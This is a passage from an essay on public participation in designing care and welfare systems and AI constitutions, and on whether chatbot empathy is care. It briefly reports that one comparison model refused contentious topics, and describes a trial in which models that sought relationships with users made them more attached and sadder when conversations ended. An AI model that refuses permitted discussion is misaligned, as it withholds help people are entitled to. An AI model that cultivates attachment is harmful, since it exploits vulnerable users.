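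A similar dispute concerns the override. HelloCare (2025) reports that former members of the working group were among those who said the government had restricted it without broad consultation. The department told The Medical Republic that it had met assessment organisations before the launch to "clarify" when they could override the tool. The Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) include a script for phone calls on the eve of the launch, in which callers invite feedback by email and promise a meeting the following week. The documents also include a prepared answer telling anyone who asked that assessors could not override the result for First Nations people. By then the Rules were settled, so feedback could affect only later versions.

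### Defining "thriving" with people in hardship

People in financial hardship had a larger role in the Turn2us co-production project because they helped write the definition. *A Coproduced Theory of Thriving* (Fabian, Alexandrova and Cinamon-Nair, 2021) lists the charity as an author and names four partners in the working group: Toni Coley, James Ryan, Gladys Eyeregba and Rudi Breakwell Bos. The Bennett Institute for Public Policy's *Lived experts lead on developing a new way of tackling poverty* (2021) counts 16 people with lived experience, presumably these four and the 12 who examined the theory at a workshop.

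The Bennett Institute for Public Policy (2021) reports that the group started from existing accounts of thriving and found them inadequate for people who use poverty charities. In the new model, money belongs to only one of three main factors, the practical means of living, which also include health and housing. Another factor is social conditions, such as freedom from discrimination. A charity that offers financial help might otherwise have measured thriving by income. If a woman's benefits rose by £40 a week but her landlord still treated her with contempt, an income measure would record a success, while the new model would show that her social conditions had not improved.

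It is harder to say how much of this came from the participants. Even without a working group, many academics would have said that income isn't enough, and nobody published the definition that the academics on this project would have written alone. The four partners may also have been closer to the charity than most people in hardship are, since Fabian and colleagues describe its lived-experience contributors as self-employed people who often work with staff. The four people who helped draft the theory probably had far more influence on it than the 12 at the workshop, who mostly commented on its wording.

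The charity has since used the theory in its internal processes and campaigns. These uses test it less severely than ranking applicants, because nobody loses a grant when two parts of the theory conflict.

Turn2us has also involved people in designing software. Eleven people who had used its Benefits Calculator, which estimates what someone can claim, met monthly to help design a new version. When staff showed them the prototype, one person said, "Everything we've said is in there!" This is encouraging, though the charity chose the quotation. The panel could influence how the calculator presents its questions, but not who qualifies for a benefit, which is set by law.

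### A public vote on a chatbot's principles

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, ran the best-known attempt to let the public write a chatbot's principles. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how about 1,000 Americans used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and can add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers kept statements with wide support, combined similar ones, and rewrote them as principles for training.

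The rewriting gave the researchers considerable influence. Saffron Huang, Divya Siddarth, Liane Lovitt and Deep Ganguli turned the public's statements into a constitution, according to the paper's list of contributions. The participants decided which ideas went forward, but they did not vote on the wording used to train the model.

About half of the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with those in the one Anthropic was using. The public's version emphasized objectivity and accessibility more. One of its principles was that answers should show understanding of people with disabilities and adapt to their needs, which is close to what Mrs Hall might want from a chatbot.

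The researchers then trained one model on each constitution. The two models did equally well on language and math tests, and people rated them equally helpful and harmless. The publicly guided model showed less bias across nine social dimensions. When users raised contentious topics, it tended to reframe the matter positively, while the other model might refuse to answer.

This is better evidence than the other exercises offer because there was a comparison model, but it has two weaknesses. First, the bias test was BBQ, which may partly measure reasoning, as described earlier. The equal mathematics scores make better reasoning a less likely explanation for the result, but they don't rule it out. Second, the comparison shows the effect of a different constitution, not the effect of who wrote it. A second team of experts with a similar interest in accessibility might have produced the same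 improvement.

*C3AI* (2025) adds that no one had yet studied how closely a model trained this way follows any specific principle in its constitution. So the principles as a whole seem to have changed the model, but there is no evidence that the disability principle made it better at talking to disabled people.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the public model's performance as a step towards more democratic AI, but warns that the process is a kind of majority rule. That could be a serious problem for care, because few people in a sample of 1,000 adults will need help with washing, and most of the others have no particular reason to think about it. The disability principle passed, so a majority can sometimes look after a minority's interests. But a principle about how to speak to someone with dementia might fail only because few voters had thought about it.

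Anthropic kept the final say. It built the public model for research, but in March 2024 it said it had added a principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. The exercise drew 38,252 votes, so one added sentence is a small result, but it did go into a product that people used.

The later *Chain of Alignment* (2024) proposed a different division of work, in which the public sets objectives and experts write the rules for meeting them. It tested this on conversations about mental health. It estimated that at least 96% of the American public supported the resulting objectives, which suggests that they were broad. The experts' rules would then settle most of the hard questions, such as when a chatbot should suggest that a lonely person phone a relative.

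In August 2025, OpenAI reported that it had asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge chatbot answers and compared their judgements with its Model Spec. The judgements mostly agreed with the Spec. Where they differed, OpenAI changed some passages and postponed or rejected other changes. It has also asked people where they disagree with the version it released in October 2026. Anthropic sought comments from outside experts and earlier Claude models on the constitution it published in January 2026. In these examples, company staff write the text and other people respond to it, so the public has less of a role in drafting than it did in 2023.

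### Whether to build the system at all

None of these groups could easily say that the system should not exist. A council of benefit recipients and advocates in Amsterdam did say so about Smart Check, which was welfare software rather than care software. It scored applications for social assistance and picked out those that the city should investigate.

The Participation Council had up to 15 members and advised the city on work and income. City staff first presented Smart Check to it in the autumn of 2021. Anke van der Vliet, a member, recalls in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) that they wanted to know, "is it to my advantage or disadvantage?" The council was still not persuaded after two more meetings, and in March 2022 it advised the city to stop. Only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so the city would process the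 personal data of 1,000 applicants to find about 30 cases, which the council called disproportionate. It also objected that treating someone's age as a sign of fraud was discriminatory, according to openresearch.amsterdam.

The city removed age and some other variables, and continued with the project. According to the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, the pilot version used 15 data points, and an employee checked each result. The council therefore changed how the model defined a suspicious application, although that was not what the council had asked for.

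The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte had all approved the project. The benefit recipients and their advocates questioned whether 3% fraud justified building the system. The reviewers seem to have either missed that question or not thought it was theirs to judge. A reviewer can check that a system handles data lawfully without asking whether it should be built. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have agreed because there was "too much emotion" in the group. That may be true of some members, but the objection about the 3% doesn't depend on emotion.

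The pilot ran on real applications in 2023. Its final evaluation found that Smart Check appeared to perform better than the old method and wrongly flagged fewer people, but could not determine whether it discriminated, openresearch.amsterdam reports. According to the Pulitzer Center article, however, the city found that the system was still neither fair nor effective. In November 2023 the responsible alderman ended the project because he could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. The city council backed him the following April.

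By November 2023, the Participation Council's advice was 20 months old. Early that month, Hans de Zwart, an outside adviser, recommended stopping, and the city had the pilot results by the end of the year. The council's objections resembled the reasons the politicians eventually gave, but that doesn't show that the council persuaded them. Its influence on the variables is much better documented. The council ceased to exist in 2024.

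### Advice, joint drafting and veto

| Exercise | Stage | What participants could do | What changed | Who had the final say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian assessment tool | Designing the questionnaire | Advise | Parts of the form, but not the decision to make the formula binding | The government |
| Turn2us | Defining the concept | Draft jointly | Thriving covers more than income | The working group on the theory, the charity on its use |
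| Collective Constitutional AI | Writing principles for training | Propose and vote on ideas | A research model, and later one principle in Claude 3 | Anthropic |
| Smart Check | Deciding whether and how to build | Advise | Age and other variables removed | The alderman and city council |

Participants had the most power over a charity's theory and a research model, where a definition they chose would cost the organisation little. They only advised where the system affected people's public benefits or funding. Four cases can't establish a pattern, especially since researchers and journalists are less likely to write about exercises that changed nothing. But organisations may share power more readily when less money depends on it.

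None of the groups had a veto. In Amsterdam, a veto would have kept real applicants out of the pilot, but it would also have left the old method in place. When the city tested its caseworkers, it found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, while the first version of Smart Check was more likely to wrongly flag men and people without Dutch nationality. Blocking a new system keeps the existing one, so anyone with a veto ought to see evidence about both. If older Australians could veto the home-care formula, the country might return to assessors whose standards seem to have varied widely from place to place.

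A more limited power might do much of the same good. Participants could have the right to see the final version before it takes effect, and to delay it for a fixed period if it differs significantly from the one they worked on. Henderson's group would then have learned of the plan to remove the override before assessors lost it. The government could still have removed it, but would have had to explain why to the people who designed the form.

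### What would show that participation improves a definition

Participation may change a definition without improving it. A council could test this by asking two groups to draft a care-need form from the same brief. One group would include nurses, social workers and officials. The other would also include care workers and people who receive care, with an equal vote. Interviewers who had seen neither form would then spend several hours with each of 300 applicants to learn what help they needed and what went wrong without it.

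Participation would have improved the definition if the mixed group's form picked up needs that the other form missed, and applicants from neither group agreed that these were needs. The council should repeat the comparison with several pairs of groups, since one group may just have had a better drafter. The result would not settle how much weight to give companionship relative to washing, because people can agree that Mrs Hall is lonely and still disagree about what the public should pay for.

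Researchers could test the effect on legitimacy separately. They could show people a single definition that older people had helped to write, and tell only a random half of them about that help. If those told trusted the definition more, but the two groups' forms were equally good at finding needs, participation would have won trust without improving the form. For Alexandrova and Fabian, whose case for co-production rests on legitimacy, that could still be worthwhile. But the trust would be misplaced if officials wrote the part that sets people's hours of care after the participants had left.

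Keeping records is an easier check. An organisation could publish its draft before the first meeting, log why it accepted or rejected each proposal, and compare the last version participants saw with the version used to decide people's care. For a system like Australia's, the comparison should cover both the formula and the rules for using it, because the government removed the override after the trials ended.

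## Whether caring language from a chatbot counts as care

Members of the public have voted on how a chatbot should speak to disabled people, and companies have written that they want their models to care. A separate question is whether a machine's kind words are care at all. If Mrs Hall types that she hasn't spoken to anyone since Tuesday and the chatbot sends a warm, sensible reply, she may have received care, or she may only have read a kind message.

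Researchers usually approach this question by showing replies to readers and asking how empathic the replies seem. *Large Language Models Produce Responses Perceived to be Empathic* (2024) states that AI does not and cannot have empathy, and instead measures whether people perceive any. Empathy was the most frequently assessed outcome in *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a systematic review.

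Such ratings are an operational definition that favours one conception of care, in which care consists of well-chosen words. They don't measure whether someone notices that Mrs Hall has stopped writing or goes round to see her, so a neighbour who answered "On my way" would probably score badly.

### What readers think of the words

The best-known experiment dates from the first weeks of ChatGPT. *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023) compared the chatbot's answers to 195 questions from an online forum with the answers volunteer doctors had given there. Three health professionals judged each pair without knowing which answer came from the chatbot. They preferred the chatbot's answer in 78.6% of their judgements, and rated 45.1% of its answers as empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the doctors'.

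The chatbot's answers averaged 211 words and the doctors' averaged 52. One person had splashed bleach in an eye and feared going blind. The doctor replied that it sounded as if they would be fine, told them to flush the eye, and gave the number for Poison Control. The chatbot said it was sorry to hear about the accident and explained at length how to rinse the eye, but its answer as printed in the paper does not include the Poison Control number. Every judge preferred the chatbot's answer, which scored 4.67 out of 5 for empathy against the doctor's 2.33. The judges had all co-written the paper, and the person who asked the question was not among them.

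Lay readers have since reached a similar conclusion. In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025) reused 65 of the questions with 1,454 Americans. Each participant read one question and answer and imagined being the patient. They rated the chatbot's answers 3.25 for empathy on average and the doctors' 2.60. Trained coders found the doctors' answers far more hurried.

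*AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which all 19 results favoured AI text, and offers an explanation. The models tested mostly followed a template: paraphrase what the person said, tell them their feelings make sense, then give advice or information. A version of this template fitted 83–90% of the AI replies in the main samples. Human replies were more varied. In the first study, 17.2% of them mentioned a similar experience of the writer's own, while none of the AI replies did. The models also rarely asked questions.

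The finding makes a high rating weaker evidence of attention to a particular person. Much the same reply could go to Mrs Hall and to thousands of other lonely people, and each of them might rate it highly. Following a template does not rule out caring, though, since nurses learn set phrases too. Newer chatbots may also ask more questions than these models did.

### When people know who wrote the reply

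Other experiments keep the words the same and change what people believe about their source. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 people. In the first, as described in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)* (Zhao, 2025), participants wrote about a recent emotional experience, waited a minute, and read a reply that they thought came from either an AI or another participant. An AI wrote all the replies.

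In one study, people who believed that a person had replied found the message more empathic and supportive, a modest effect of about a third of a standard deviation. Zhao found a slightly larger effect among 272 people, although even those who knew they were reading AI text rated its empathy above 8 out of 10. In Rubin's studies, participants who suspected that their supposedly human correspondent had used AI also felt less empathy from the message.

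Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, found little evidence of this penalty in two experiments with 641 and 500 people. Their participants judged advice about a stranger's possible breakup, whereas Rubin's had described their own troubles. This may explain the different results, because people probably care more about the source of a message when it is meant for them. Ruben and colleagues, who asked readers to imagine being the patient, found that both the text and the label mattered. Readers gave the highest empathy ratings, averaging 3.65, to chatbot answers they believed a doctor had written.

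If care consisted only of words, the label should make no difference. Festor and colleagues report that Rubin's studies also found people would wait significantly longer for a human reply when they could have had an AI one at once. Someone who thinks care is only words could call the label's effect a prejudice against machines, but that is harder to say about the waiting. People give up time when they wait, so waiting is better evidence of what they value than a rating is.

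### What happens over weeks

A chatbot's supportive messages can improve people's mood without making them less lonely. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial in which 296 first-semester students spent two weeks texting an unfamiliar student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend", or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, by around 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Yet the chatbot expressed more empathy than the students did, and it left people in a less negative mood than journaling did, so a researcher who measured only mood would have reported a success.

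*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger trial, in which 2,028 British adults talked to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers varied how strongly the model sought a relationship with the user. People became more attached to the versions that sought one and were sadder when conversations ended, though they found those versions less engaging over time. The month of use had no discernible benefit for their psychological and social health.

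Other evidence is mixed. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial with 183 people in which daily chats with an AI companion reduced loneliness no more than word games did. *CoMPASS* (2026) cites two studies in which chatbots reduced loneliness about as much as human contact did. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI, and 439 of them again about a year later. Users who stayed heavily engaged spent less time with other people in person, which was associated with lower wellbeing. The associations were small, and people whose social lives were already shrinking may have turned to the chatbot for that reason.

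Programs built for therapy have done better in some trials. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports significant improvements among 106 people with depression, anxiety or an eating disorder, who said they could trust the chatbot about as much as a professional. However, *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) reports no significant differences in depression or anxiety among 185 adults randomly assigned to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or no treatment.

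*AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* (Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring, 2026) reports a Swedish trial of a nine-week online course for adults with social anxiety. Some received written feedback from a therapist, and others received feedback that an AI drafted and a psychologist approved without changes. The researchers told half of each group that their feedback came from the other source. Before the course, people found it more credible when they imagined human feedback. But neither the real source nor the one people believed in had a detectable effect on their anxiety or on the bond they felt with whoever was helping them.

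The trial supports judging care by results less strongly than it first appears to, because it stopped early, with 263 people of a planned 480, and could not rule out that the AI feedback was meaningfully worse. People who took the course with no feedback also improved about as much as the rest. The course itself may have caused most of the improvement, in which case the trial is a poor test of whether it matters who responds.

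None of these trials focused on people like Mrs Hall. Elizabeth Dunn, senior author on the texting study, pointed out that students have many chances to meet people and AI companions might be valuable to someone more isolated, such as an elderly adult.

### The argument for withholding the word

Emmer De Albuquerque Green and colleagues would not call any of this care. They argue that care is a relationship, which exists in presence, trust and small acts of recognition, and that AI systems neither feel nor relate, "even if some people may contest this". They also worry that people who accept machine "care" will come to expect less of care. In their view, technology should remain a tool, and companies should stop using the language of caregivers.

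The claim that care is a relationship fits what Mrs Hall's daughter wants, but not some established uses of the word, such as a professional's legal duty of care. A worker who washes Mrs Hall gently and well while worrying about her own rent has still given care. If the worker doesn't need to feel anything to give care, a lack of feeling cannot by itself disqualify a chatbot from giving it.

Tronto treats responsibility as a phase of care, and its absence is a better reason to doubt that a chatbot's caring language counts as care. A worker who finds Mrs Hall on the floor has to act, and will have to explain herself if she doesn't. A chatbot can urge Mrs Hall to call for help, but unless somebody has connected it to an alarm and agreed to answer, nobody has taken responsibility for her. A company could meet at least part of this objection by changing how it sets up the service, without building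 a machine that feels.

People who judge care by results can point to users who say a chatbot helped them. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who turned to chatbots when they were lonely and found the conversations significant despite knowing they were artificial. In a survey of 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, 30 said without being asked that it had halted their suicidal thoughts. The survey had no comparison group, but it would be callous to tell those students that nothing of value had happened. Still, something can help without being care. A painkiller may do more for a woman's sore hip than a visit from her daughter, but nobody thinks the painkiller cares for her.

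It is harder to test whether machines feel. Users' impressions are weak evidence, because Kirk and colleagues found that four weeks of conversation shifted people's beliefs about whether AI is conscious. Whether machines relate to people depends partly on what a relationship needs. The students in the texting study were more likely to respond in kind to a person than to the chatbot, and the lead author, Ruo-Ning Li, thinks AI companions may lack the chance to give support. If so, Mrs Hall might gain more from a lonely pen friend she could support than from a chatbot that always listens.

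The claim about falling expectations is a prediction, and the evidence for it is indirect. Zhang's finding about in-person contact fits it, but people can see less of each other without expecting less. In BFHU's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI*, Anat Perry, one of Rubin's co-authors, describes a slightly different fear, that people may come to assume every message is AI-generated, which would make sincere words feel hollow. Kind messages would then lose value, though visits might gain some. Expectations could even rise. Readers in the study by Ruben and colleagues said they would like a doctor to answer them the way the chatbot did, and patients who get used to such answers may become less willing to accept a rushed one.

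The prediction seems more plausible for officials looking for savings than for Mrs Hall, who will probably notice that nobody has come, whatever the app is called.

### Noddings's test

Noddings requires that the other person recognise the care. This counts against the empathy ratings, since the people who rated Ayers's replies were not the people who needed help. It also gives users' reports more weight than Green and colleagues' argument does. If Mrs Hall feels that the chatbot has listened, an important part of what Noddings wanted seems to be present. It was missing for the parents who were smiled at but not listened to by people at their daughter's school.

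But Noddings also requires the carer to care, and a person can recognise only what is really there. In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), almost all interviewees called AI empathy a simulation, and most said that it differed from human empathy in "caring". One said that users "fake" themselves into believing in it because that is more comforting. People who take this view feel comfort but don't recognise any care. A user who sincerely believes the chatbot cares doesn't recognise care either if the belief is false. So a chatbot can pass Noddings's test only if it does care, which is what the two sides dispute.

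Much human care also fails Noddings's test of engrossment. The worker who talks over Mrs Hall's head while washing her is not engrossed in her, and Mrs Hall knows it. Anyone who uses Noddings to deny that chatbots care should also be ready to deny that many paid visits count as care.

### Laws about titles and therapy

Lawmakers have mostly regulated professional titles and services, not the word "care." Zeavin warned in *Care as a Tool, Care as a Weapon* that the word is so broad that an app can claim to look after the mind without counting as therapy, and so escape oversight.

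Three American states passed relevant laws in 2025, all in force by January 2026. Oregon barred nonhuman entities, including AI, from using nursing titles such as "registered nurse". California's AB 489 bars AI products from using terms that imply a licensed person is providing the care or advice, in advertising or in what the product tells users. Illinois went further and prohibited AI therapy itself. Licensed therapists there may use AI for paperwork, but may not let it conduct therapy with clients or make treatment decisions on its own, and violations can bring fines of up to $10,000.

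Industry objections have focused on Illinois. The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that the makers of Ash, a therapy app, had stopped serving people there and told would-be users that the law banned apps like theirs while leaving general chatbots free to cause harm. The objection has some merit, because a third of Kirk's British participants had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the past year, most of them through general-purpose products such as ChatGPT. Developers also argue that human therapists are scarce. How much patients would lose under a ban depends on whether the apps work, and trials so far have had conflicting results.

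Laws about wording can also change what a chatbot is called and little else. The Associated Press reported that the website of another app, Earkick, had called its chatbot an empathetic counsellor and later called it a chatbot for self-care. All three laws still allow a chatbot to tell Mrs Hall that it cares about her, as long as it doesn't pose as a nurse or offer her therapy.

Laws that restrict titles such as "nurse" are easier to defend than a ban on the word "care" would be. The title implies training, a licence and a regulator who can take that licence away. Anyone can check whether a product has these without deciding what goes on inside it.

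### What evidence could change minds

Researchers could test the prediction about expectations by giving people the same chatbot, but describing it to half of them as a companion that cares and to the rest as a conversation program. A few months later, they could ask how many visits a week someone like Mrs Hall should get. If the first group chose fewer visits, Green and colleagues would have good evidence that the word "care" does harm. If both groups gave the same answer, Green and colleagues should worry less about the word and more about the product. The researchers should repeat the test with council officials, whose expectations determine budgets.

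The earlier suggestion of a months-long study of chatbot users could become a randomised trial that gives isolated older people a chatbot, a volunteer who phones, both or neither. Researchers would also check whether relatives or services had reduced their support. If people with the chatbot were less lonely and saw others just as often, critics would have to drop much of their claim about harm. If they felt cared for but saw fewer people, the chatbot's defenders could no longer rely on users' satisfaction.

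Even if the chatbot matched the volunteer on every measure in the trial, people would still disagree about whether it had provided care. Some would say that care doesn't require feeling, and others that people had received the benefits of care without being cared for. A council doesn't have to settle that argument before it buys a chatbot. It can record chatbot conversations separately from visits, so that nobody counts one as the other when planning next year's budget.
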